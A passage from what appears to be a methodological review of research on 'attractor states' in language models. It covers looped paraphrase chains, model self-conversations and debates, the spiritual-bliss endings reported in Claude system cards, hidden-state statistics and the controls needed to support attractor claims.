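Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains and looked for convergence in the text's properties instead of its wording. They gave six models the same 20 human-written texts, five times each. The model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and its output became the next input, for 50 rounds. After each round, the researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

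They took the idea of an attractor from cultural attraction theory, which studies how ideas change as people pass them on. In that field, an attractor is a variant that such changes are especially likely to produce. To estimate one, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

A flatter line means stronger attraction. The attractor is the point where the line predicts no change, I/(1 − s). For example, if I is 0.02 and s is 0.1, the attractor is at about 0.022, a text with a toxicity of 0.8 ends at 0.10, and a text with none ends at 0.02.

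The slope measures how much a chain's final value depends on its starting value, which isn't quite the same as attraction. A program that ignored its input and wrote a random text each time would never settle, but its slope would be near zero, which would count as the strongest possible attractor. The slope also depends on the length of the chain. If each round kept 90% of a text's distance from the equilibrium, the slope would be 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.005 after 50.

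Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction for the more open-ended tasks, and for toxicity than for length. The result for tasks is to be expected if the slope measures forgetting, because a model told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning has to preserve much of it. The distribution of a property after many rounds often differed significantly from its distribution after the first, so the chains do show a tendency that a single response would not. But convergence in a property is not the same as convergence to a set of texts, because two texts can be equally free of toxicity and have nothing else in common.

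### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known claim about conversations comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages representing silence.

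Ko and Geiping report that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression. The system card, however, gives 90% to 100% for the early turn to philosophy and no figure for the spiritual ending beyond "most". Its other measurements are counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" occurred in all of them, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5%. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5%, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them.

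Anthropic called this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state". Its best evidence comes from automated safety tests in which an auditing model gave Opus 4 specific and sometimes harmful tasks. Opus 4 entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. This shows that the model can reach the state from very different starting conditions, even while another participant is pursuing something else, though most of the interactions did not reach it in that time.

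When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before using any spiritual language. The state therefore depends on forcing the conversation to continue. Similarly, forbidding the end-of-text token changes the long-run behaviour of a single model. Anthropic doesn't describe any test in which someone changed the subject after the spiritual language had begun and then checked whether it returned.

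In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of several models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model again held 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, and the endings differed greatly:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
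| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The set-up was the same for every model, so the kind of ending must depend on training rather than on simply connecting two language models. Consciousness was also the main topic of 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but of fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 list no section on such conversations.

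The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* extends the test to models from many companies. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns from each of five opening prompts, and its endings were roughly consistent across the prompts. But the prompts were similar, since all five invited the model to talk about anything, so the agreement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's safety tests. Some of the reported states are also rare. In one ending, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been a human all along, and the author said in the post's comments that this had occurred only once.

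*Mapping LLM attractor states*, a post by Bricknell (2026), uses the word "attractor" for a result that involves no loop. Bricknell gave 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3, asked the model at the end of each what it was "feeling", and found five clusters in the answers. One cluster was sensual in tone, and about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic. Because each conversation produced only one answer, the clusters describe how responses vary with the input, and the procedure cannot show whether the model stays in a cluster or returns to it.

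### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping had two models debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model in support and the other opposed. They turned each reply into a vector with a separate program, SBERT, and subtracted the average vector for the topic. The resulting vector mostly reflects how a reply differs from others on the same topic, so debates on unrelated topics can end in the same region if their styles are similar.

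When both debaters were copies of one model, the trajectories of different models started close together and then separated. To measure how distinct the final regions were, Ko and Geiping took each model's final replies and calculated

S = (mean squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies) / (mean squared distance to the centre of its own)

The scores (S) ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above one as evidence of separation. But S can never be below one, because the mean squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. If two models both had final replies at −1 and +1 on a line, each set would have a spread of 1 and the mean squared distance between them would be 2, so S would be 2 even though the sets are identical. Four of the eight models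 scored below 2. Ko and Geiping also report an F-ratio, which compares variation between models with variation within them and does not have this flaw.

Their other checks are more informative. The regions remained when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, scoring 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next model mentioned scored 0.116. Anthropic found the same tendency when it used open-ended prompts instead of debates, with the conversation itself being Haiku 4.5's main subject half the time. Seeing a similar habit in two different set-ups is good evidence that it comes from the model.

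Copies of Grok 4.1 on opposite sides of a debate produced similar vectors while continuing to disagree. Their replies had converged in style, which the SBERT vectors mainly captured, but not in the position they defended. A set of states that conversations are claimed to converge to has to be narrow enough to limit what the models will write next. The set of replies that sound like Grok is too broad, because it includes arguments for and against almost anything.

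Ko and Geiping also paired different models to see which one moved towards the other. They define the pull on a model as the fraction of the way it moves from its self-play endpoint towards its partner's. The average was 0.266 for Claude Haiku and 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Random variation inflates these figures, because the formula measures both the model's movement and the direction to its partner from the same self-play endpoint. If that endpoint is off to one side by chance, the movement and the direction both point back the other way, so the model seems to move towards its partner. If the variation between runs, as a mean squared distance, equalled the squared distance between the two models' average endpoints, the formula would give a pull of about one-third even if neither model influenced the other.

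The partners probably do influence each other. Across 17 pairs, the two debaters' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than those of the same models talking to copies of themselves. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation more than they did with their own copies. But the partner was present throughout, like a constant input. One could test for return by replacing the partner with a copy of the first model halfway through and checking whether the conversation moves back to that model's usual region.

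### Repetition as a rival explanation

Many of these endings look like the ordinary repetition that Pipis and colleagues studied, in which each repeat makes the next more likely. In one transcript in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of a model keep exchanging the same two short remarks about climbing grades, word for word. A commenter measured how far each model's transcripts could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. Trinity Large's transcripts shrank 57-fold, compared with about 12-fold for Claude Opus 4.5's, so models differ greatly in how literally they repeat themselves.

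A conversation could stay where it is because the model copies earlier messages, even if no wider region draws it in. After 20 messages containing only a folded-hands emoji, another one is the obvious continuation. If copying is the cause, removing those messages might be enough to end the pattern. Anthropic also found that models often began with a small shared project, abandoned it within a few turns, and then either tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetitive loops.

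Copying cannot explain the paraphrase cycles, because the model never sees the version from two rounds earlier. It can sustain a theme such as spiritual bliss, but it does not explain why a model arrives at that theme, and different Claude models arrived at different ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the model has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, too weak to notice in a single reply, which grows as two instances of the model respond to each other. The two explanations are compatible, since a bias could select the theme and copying could then sustain it.

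In the cubic map, growth near the repelling point at zero explains why the state moves away, but not why it settles at one. Similarly, explaining how the theme builds up in a conversation doesn't show whether it would build up again after an interruption.

### What hidden states would add

SBERT vectors depend only on the text, and a different encoder could give different distances between the same replies. Hidden states come from the model that will write the next reply, so they are closer to what determines its behaviour. Two messages with similar SBERT vectors may lead to very different next-token probabilities, and the reverse is also possible. Recording hidden states or next-token probabilities at the start of each reply would show whether they also converge in conversations that seem to have converged.

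Hidden states hold no memory that the text lacks, so their main advantage is that experimenters can change them. Lu and colleagues, as Ko and Geiping point out, found that models drift along the Assistant direction in long conversations, especially those involving reflection on the model itself. An experimenter could track a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4 along such a direction, push the hidden states back towards the usual Assistant for one reply, and then let the conversation continue without intervening. If the experimenter also removed the earlier spiritual messages and the spiritual language still returned, copying from those messages could not explain it.

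### The case for the looser word

One can defend calling these endings attractors on practical grounds, without showing that they meet Milnor's definition. A developer who plans to let two agents talk unattended for hours needs to know how such conversations usually end, and tests of single replies don't reveal it. The endings are reproducible enough to predict, and they differ between models in ways that a developer can measure before release. The paraphrase cycles also had a practical consequence. When Wang and colleagues used repeated paraphrasing to create extra training data for a news classifier, its accuracy was 83.8% when they kept the most predictable candidate in each round and 84.4% when they kept the least predictable.

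The word "attractor" also implies a return after a disturbance, which these frequencies can't show. If two agents have stopped working and begun exchanging emoji, a developer who knows only that 57% of conversations end this way can't tell whether deleting the recent messages would keep the agents working or whether they would return to emoji.

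## Controls, and the steps from measurement to an attractor claim

A variance share or a determinism score supports an attractor claim only if it would have been different without an attractor. Researchers can check this by computing the same statistic on surrogate data, which are artificial trajectories that keep chosen properties of the real ones but lack the property being tested for. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) sets out the method for short, noisy recordings such as brain waves and sunspot counts. In such data, ordinary correlation between neighbouring measurements can produce estimates of dimension and Lyapunov exponents that falsely indicate chaos.

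### Testing against surrogate data

The test starts from a null hypothesis, a simpler process that might explain the data. The researcher chooses a statistic, generates many surrogates from the simpler process, and compares the statistic's value for the real data, Q, with its values for the surrogates. Theiler and colleagues measure the difference as

S = |Q − μ| / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the surrogates. If a real trajectory has a determinism of 0.62, and the surrogates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, S is 3.

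In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz prefer to rank the values because many of these statistics do not follow a bell curve. With 19 surrogates there are 20 values, so the real one has a 5% chance of being the highest if the null hypothesis is true. Testing for both unusually high and unusually low values at the same 5% level takes 39 surrogates. The researcher also has to choose the statistic before looking at the data, because trying 20 independent statistics at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the null hypothesis is true.

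*Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) points out that a surrogate test can rule out explanations of the data but can never confirm one. Schreiber and Schmitz made a series with irregular bursts by repeatedly applying x′ = 0.9x plus a random number, then cubing the results. In a recording of neurons, such bursts might suggest that many cells sometimes fire together. Surrogates with the same values and the same correlations over time fully accounted for them.

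The usual tests are for nonlinearity, but linear systems can have attraction too. One of Theiler and colleagues' null hypotheses is the rule x′ = a + bx plus a random number. When b is between 0 and 1, this rule pulls the state towards a/(1 − b), so a system with attraction can satisfy the null hypothesis. To test an attractor claim, researchers need controls that lack the supposed source of attraction.

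### Four controls for hidden states

| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | Every recorded state | The result depends only on which states occurred |
| Random walk with matched steps | The size of each step | Any running sum of such steps would look the same |
| Text fed in by the experimenter | The tokens | The states return because later input is the same |
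| Untrained weights | The architecture, tokenizer and text | The architecture or tokenizer alone produces the result |

Shuffling hidden states can test a measure that depends on their order, but not a PCA result, because PCA ignores order. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) trained a classifier on token trajectories to recognise garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong grammatical reading before correcting it. When the experimenters shuffled the states, accuracy on new sentences was only about 56%, so the original classifier had used their order. Shuffling is a weak control for attraction, though, because it also destroys the order in a random walk, which has no attractor.

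Some shuffling controls have only one possible outcome. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report "attractor-like" convergence in three small models. At each layer, they subtracted the average distance between prompts in the same category from the average distance between prompts in different categories. The difference peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle and later layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they assigned the categories at random. The prompts therefore grouped by category.

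Pandey and colleagues also found that shuffling the layers removed the steady rise in the index. But they calculated the index separately for each layer, so shuffling only reordered the same values and would break up a steady rise whatever its cause. The index can also rise without any category contracting, as can the separation between concepts that Chytas and Singh measured. Pandey and colleagues call their findings observational, and one figure caption refers to "mock data", so the exact numbers need replication.

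Layer trajectories are running sums and can look low-dimensional for that reason alone, so a random walk with matched steps is a stricter control. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compares each trajectory with 1,000 such walks by counting turns of less than 80 or more than 100 degrees. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost never that far from perpendicular, so any consistent tendency for steps to align with or oppose each other would produce more of these turns than the random walks have. The paper attributes an excess of such turns to what the model has learned, but only a comparison with untrained weights could show that.

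The third control matters because a transformer computes the same hidden states for a text, apart from rounding, whether it generated the text or received it as input. A recording of an undisturbed run therefore cannot show what the feedback loop contributes, but editing the text can. Suppose an experimenter replaces ten tokens and then feeds in the original continuation. The hidden states may move back towards their old values simply because the later tokens are the same. If the model generates the continuation instead, the old pattern can return only through the tokens it generates.

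For the fourth control, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) ran its full analysis of layer trajectories on four untrained networks, using the same texts and tokenizer. Networks with random weights differ from trained ones in many ways, so early training checkpoints can provide a closer comparison.

A result that passes one control may fail the next. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) studied networks trained on gene data and found that many convincing signals disappeared under stricter controls. Its strictest test required the real value to exceed the 95th percentile of every kind of control.

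### What a cosine of −0.4 means

The cosine of about −0.4 that Anderson found between successive steps is close to the −0.5 expected from unrelated states, a value that follows from a short calculation. Suppose h₁, h₂ and h₃ are independent random vectors, and each coordinate has variance σ². The steps h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂ share only h₂, so their covariance in each coordinate is −σ². Each step has variance 2σ², which gives a correlation of

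−σ² / 2σ² = −1/2

In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between the steps is close to −0.5. *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry* (2026) gives the same derivation and therefore uses −0.5, not 0, as the chance level.

Anderson's "coherence" is this average cosine, taken from token to token in the final layer. It was −0.40 in six combinations of subject and model and −0.42 in the other two. Anderson suggests that the negative value comes from attention and feed-forward blocks opposing each other. But those blocks alternate through the depth of the model, whereas the measured steps go from one token to the next within a single layer.

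A rule with no oscillation can give the same result. If h′ = ah plus a fresh random vector, the expected cosine in the long run is

−(1 − a) / 2

With a = 0.2 this is −0.4, and with a = 0.16 it is −0.42. The measured values would then mean only that neighbouring states are slightly more alike than unrelated ones. They are also consistent with attraction, because without the random vector this rule draws every state to 0. Real hidden states vary in length and are not equally spread in all directions, so the best baseline would come from shuffling the states within each text, and only the difference from that baseline needs an explanation.

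### Composite and preset measures

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, combined two statistics from neuroscience into one index. GPT-2-medium generated 256 tokens in each of 15 trials under five conditions. In one condition it answered reasoning prompts, and in another it repeated a phrase. In the other three, it answered the reasoning prompts with the temperature set to 2.5, with attention heads removed from its last four blocks, or with noise added to the weights in those blocks.

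The index is the average of two standardized parts. The first is based on an exponent that measures how long fluctuations in the hidden states persist, and it is highest when the exponent is 0.7, a value typical of the waking brain. The second, which Ugail and Howard call metastability, is how much the synchrony between hidden-state coordinates varies over time. This differs from the metastable states of a system with random input.

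| Condition | Index | Metastability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.411 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning, noise in weights | 0.191 | 0.040 |
| Reasoning, heads removed | 0.167 | 0.039 |
| Reasoning, temperature 2.5 | −0.194 | 0.040 |
| Repetition | −0.575 | 0.039 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, ordinary reasoning differed significantly only from reasoning at high temperature. The paper reports a t value of 2.48 for the comparison between reasoning and repetition, but its published means and standard errors imply a value of about 7.9.

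The results for the damaged models must come from differences in their texts. Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20 to 23 but recorded blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, and damage to a later block can affect an earlier one only by changing which tokens the model writes. If all three versions of the model had read the same text, their recordings would have been identical. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions also differ in vocabulary and repetitiveness. The index may help distinguish kinds of text, but neither part of it measures whether a state returns after a push.

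Simpler measures do not transfer well between models or datasets. Damirchi and colleagues tried to distinguish correct from incorrect answers by how far the hidden state moves at each layer, how that distance changes, how sharply the path turns and how long it is overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance moved at each layer worked best and sometimes beat the model's own accuracy, but not consistently across datasets. In Qwen2.5-14B, no measure came close to the model's accuracy. A link between curvature and good reasoning in one model therefore has to be tested again in the next.

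### A ring of tokens

An experimental procedure can also create dynamics that look like a property of the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes spending four months mistaking such dynamics for a property of the model.

The experiments use a closed ring of tokens. In each sweep, a program visits every position once in random order and resamples its token from the model's probabilities, given only the tokens within a chosen radius. The ring is the full state, and its size never changes. In ordinary generation, by contrast, the model never rewrites an earlier token. When Vera Zúñiga changed one token during ordinary generation in three small models, the error persisted in every trial.

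To measure sensitivity, the program runs two rings that differ in one token, using the same random numbers and visiting order for both. Where the surrounding tokens agree, both rings draw the same new token, so identical rings stay identical and every later difference comes from the changed token. The exponent is the rate at which the number of differing positions grows before it levels off. It resembles a Lyapunov exponent, but the initial difference is a whole token rather than an infinitely small displacement. Before using the method on language models, Vera Zúñiga tested it on a simple random system in which theory predicts the spread of differences exactly, and every cell matched the prediction.

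As the temperature fell, the rings froze suddenly at a critical value between 0.4343 and 0.4391. The way they froze matched directed percolation, a class of phase transitions. In Pythia-410M, the frozen state was mostly newline tokens. At very low temperature, the program almost always picks the most probable token, and repeating that choice led to the newline from 18 of 24 random starts.

Three changes to the procedure removed the effect. Placing a single beginning-of-text marker before the tokens cut the most common token's share of the ring from 74.4% to 24.1%. Using a radius of three or more also prevented this kind of collapse, as did switching to models trained to fill in missing words from the surrounding text.

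Vera Zúñiga tested 19 models over a 70-fold range of sizes and concludes that the transition is a property of the probe, not of any model. This is slightly too strong, because the same procedure made Pythia-410M collapse but not GPT-2-medium. The newline appears to be a real attractor of the low-temperature loop for some models, but this is little evidence of how they write ordinary text.

The Lyapunov exponent did provide information about the model when Vera Zúñiga kept the procedure fixed and measured it at different points in Pythia-410M's training. It was −0.02 after 256 training steps, 0.07 after 512 and 0.19 after 1,000, and then stayed between about 0.16 and 0.18 until step 143,000. Before the change of sign, whether it was positive depended on the random seed, but afterwards it was positive in all 48 runs. Only the weights had changed, so training must have caused the difference.

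The same exponent is little use for comparing trained models. Across ten of them it varied by only 0.051, while changing the radius and temperature moved it between 0.122 and 0.804. The share of the ring held by the most common token ranked models much more consistently. Vera Zúñiga calls this the "attractor share", although it measures how common a token is, not whether the ring returns to that token after a disturbance.

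Four other conclusions had to be withdrawn:

- One relied on a calibration with 512 tokens and 200 sweeps, although the experiment used 96 tokens and 40 sweeps.
- Another treated runs that shared a visiting order as independent. This made the error bars about eight times too small and reversed the conclusion.
- A third came from a fitting method that could improve its score by shortening the stretch of data it had to match.
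- The fourth used a test that could not distinguish the competing explanations even in a system with a known answer.

Checks on systems with known answers revealed these errors, which review had missed. A separate programming mistake produced a correlation of 0.83 for a quantity that never varied.

Vera Zúñiga's remedy is to vary the procedure and the model one at a time, starting with the procedure. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, shows why this matters for loops that feed text back to a model. In loops where each output of GPT-4o-mini replaced the previous text, inserting a passage almost always changed where the loop ended, but the inserted passage had become the next state. When the model only read the passage and its own output became the next state, the endpoint changed in 12% to 32% of cases.

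### Seven premises of an attractor claim

An argument from recorded hidden states to an attractor needs the following premises:

| Premise | Test | What PCA, RQA or an exponent can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The state is complete | Restart the system from the recorded state alone and compare what follows | RQA can find moments with similar states but different continuations, which suggest missing information |
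| The rule is fixed | Hold the weights, outside input, decoding and memory handling constant | RQA in successive windows can reveal a change, but it can also vary under a fixed rule |
| The set is invariant | Apply the rule to the whole set and check that it maps onto itself | PCA can help locate the set, and RQA can suggest its period |
| Displaced states return | Push the full state by several sizes and in several directions | Exponents cover very small pushes, and PCA can suggest directions |
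| Many starts arrive | Choose varied starts in advance and count how many reach the set | Cross recurrence plots can show whether different runs reach the same states |
| The behaviour outlasts transients | Run the system much longer and remove temporary input | RQA can reveal slow drift, and an exponent should settle as the run gets longer |
| The result survives controls | Use surrogates, and vary the model and procedure separately | All three provide statistics to compare with the controls |

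Akarlar's model of correct and false answers does not satisfy the first premise. It defines the state as the residual stream vector at one layer and assumes a function that maps this state to the next one each time the model writes a token. In general there is no such function, because the next vector depends on the whole text. A single vector might still contain nearly all the relevant information. One could test this by finding pairs of texts with almost the same vector, adding the same token to both and measuring how far apart the next vectors are.

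Requiring a fixed rule may seem too strict, because people use language models with changing prompts and growing texts. The paraphrase cycles that Wang and colleagues found persisted under random changes of prompt and model. Such robustness is worth reporting, but researchers then have to specify which changes their claim covers and define attraction for a changing rule, since forward and pullback attraction can differ.

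The third premise is hard to establish mainly because finite measurements cannot distinguish a fixed state from a very slow drift. Jones overcame this problem for a few soft-token cycles by proving that they exist. With greedy decoding and a fixed window, an exact repetition of the window is enough to prove a cycle. A region such as "spiritual language" is harder to test because researchers can always widen its definition to include whatever the model writes next, so they should fix its boundary before they run the test.

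A system can return after a push for reasons other than attraction. Kaplanski ran pairs of loops from the same prompt without disturbing them, and random sampling alone made about 35% of the pairs end in different clusters. Inserting 400 tokens raised this to about 67%, an increase of roughly 32 percentage points.

The amount of text the software kept also affected recovery. After 400 tokens were inserted, about 36% of loops ended outside their original cluster when the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters, compared with about half when it kept the whole history. Some of the apparent recovery therefore came from the software deleting the inserted text. A return to the original cluster is also weak evidence of an attractor if unrelated runs often end there too.

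The share of starting texts that lead to a given pattern of hidden states depends on how researchers choose the texts, because there is no natural way to pick a random text. For example, 30% of news articles might lead to the pattern, but no computer programs. A claim about the size of a basin of attraction therefore applies only to the kinds of text sampled.

No finite run can rule out a later escape. In Kaplanski's full-history loops, the loop seemed less likely to stay in its new cluster after the largest insertions than after somewhat smaller ones, but running the loops for 50 more steps shrank this difference by 73%. A paper can instead claim that a pattern lasts for a stated number of steps, which is often enough in practice. As in the neuroscientists' tests, the pattern should also persist after the input that started it has gone.

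Researchers can always add another control, and a control that preserves attraction can hide a real effect. They should therefore prioritize controls for simpler processes that could plausibly have produced their result. No control can replace a direct test of whether displaced states return, because ruling out a random walk does not show that they do.

### One claim with numbers

A hypothetical attractor claim about a language model might read, "With greedy decoding and a window of 512 tokens, the model has an attracting cycle in which it repeats a 32-token apology. After someone replaces the newest 16 tokens, it returns to the cycle at least 90% of the time."

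The software recomputes everything from a window of the last 512 tokens, never allows the end-of-text token, and does the arithmetic in the same order each time. The window is therefore the complete state, and the update rule is fixed. In one run, 16 copies of the apology fill the window, and 32 steps later the window is exactly the same. The 32 windows in this cycle form an invariant set, and the cycle will continue unless someone intervenes.

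Before going further, the experimenters write down which results would count against the claim. The claim fails if fewer than 180 of 200 edited runs return to the exact cycle within 5,000 tokens, if fewer than 50 of 1,000 unrelated starting texts reach the cycle within 50,000 tokens, or if an untrained copy of the model returns to its own cycles after edits as often as the trained model does.

The perturbation test replaces the 16 most recent tokens with passages from other texts and lets the model write the continuation. Of the 200 edited runs, 190 (95%) return to the cycle. Only 140 of 1,000 starting texts (14%), which include news, fiction and computer code, reach the cycle, so its frequency alone does not explain the return rate. The claim also passes the comparison with an untrained copy of the model, in which 62 of 200 edited runs (31%) return to their cycles.

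Further tests show the limits of the attractor claim. When the experimenters replace 64 tokens, only 70 of 200 runs return to the attractor, whereas the model usually recovers from the smaller edit. When they double the window to 1,024 tokens, the apology no longer repeats indefinitely. The claim therefore applies only to this model with this window and this way of choosing tokens.

Even if none of the 200 edited runs had returned, a PCA plot of the original recording would still show the final-layer states tracing a closed path through 32 points, and their determinism would still be 100% with a small threshold.
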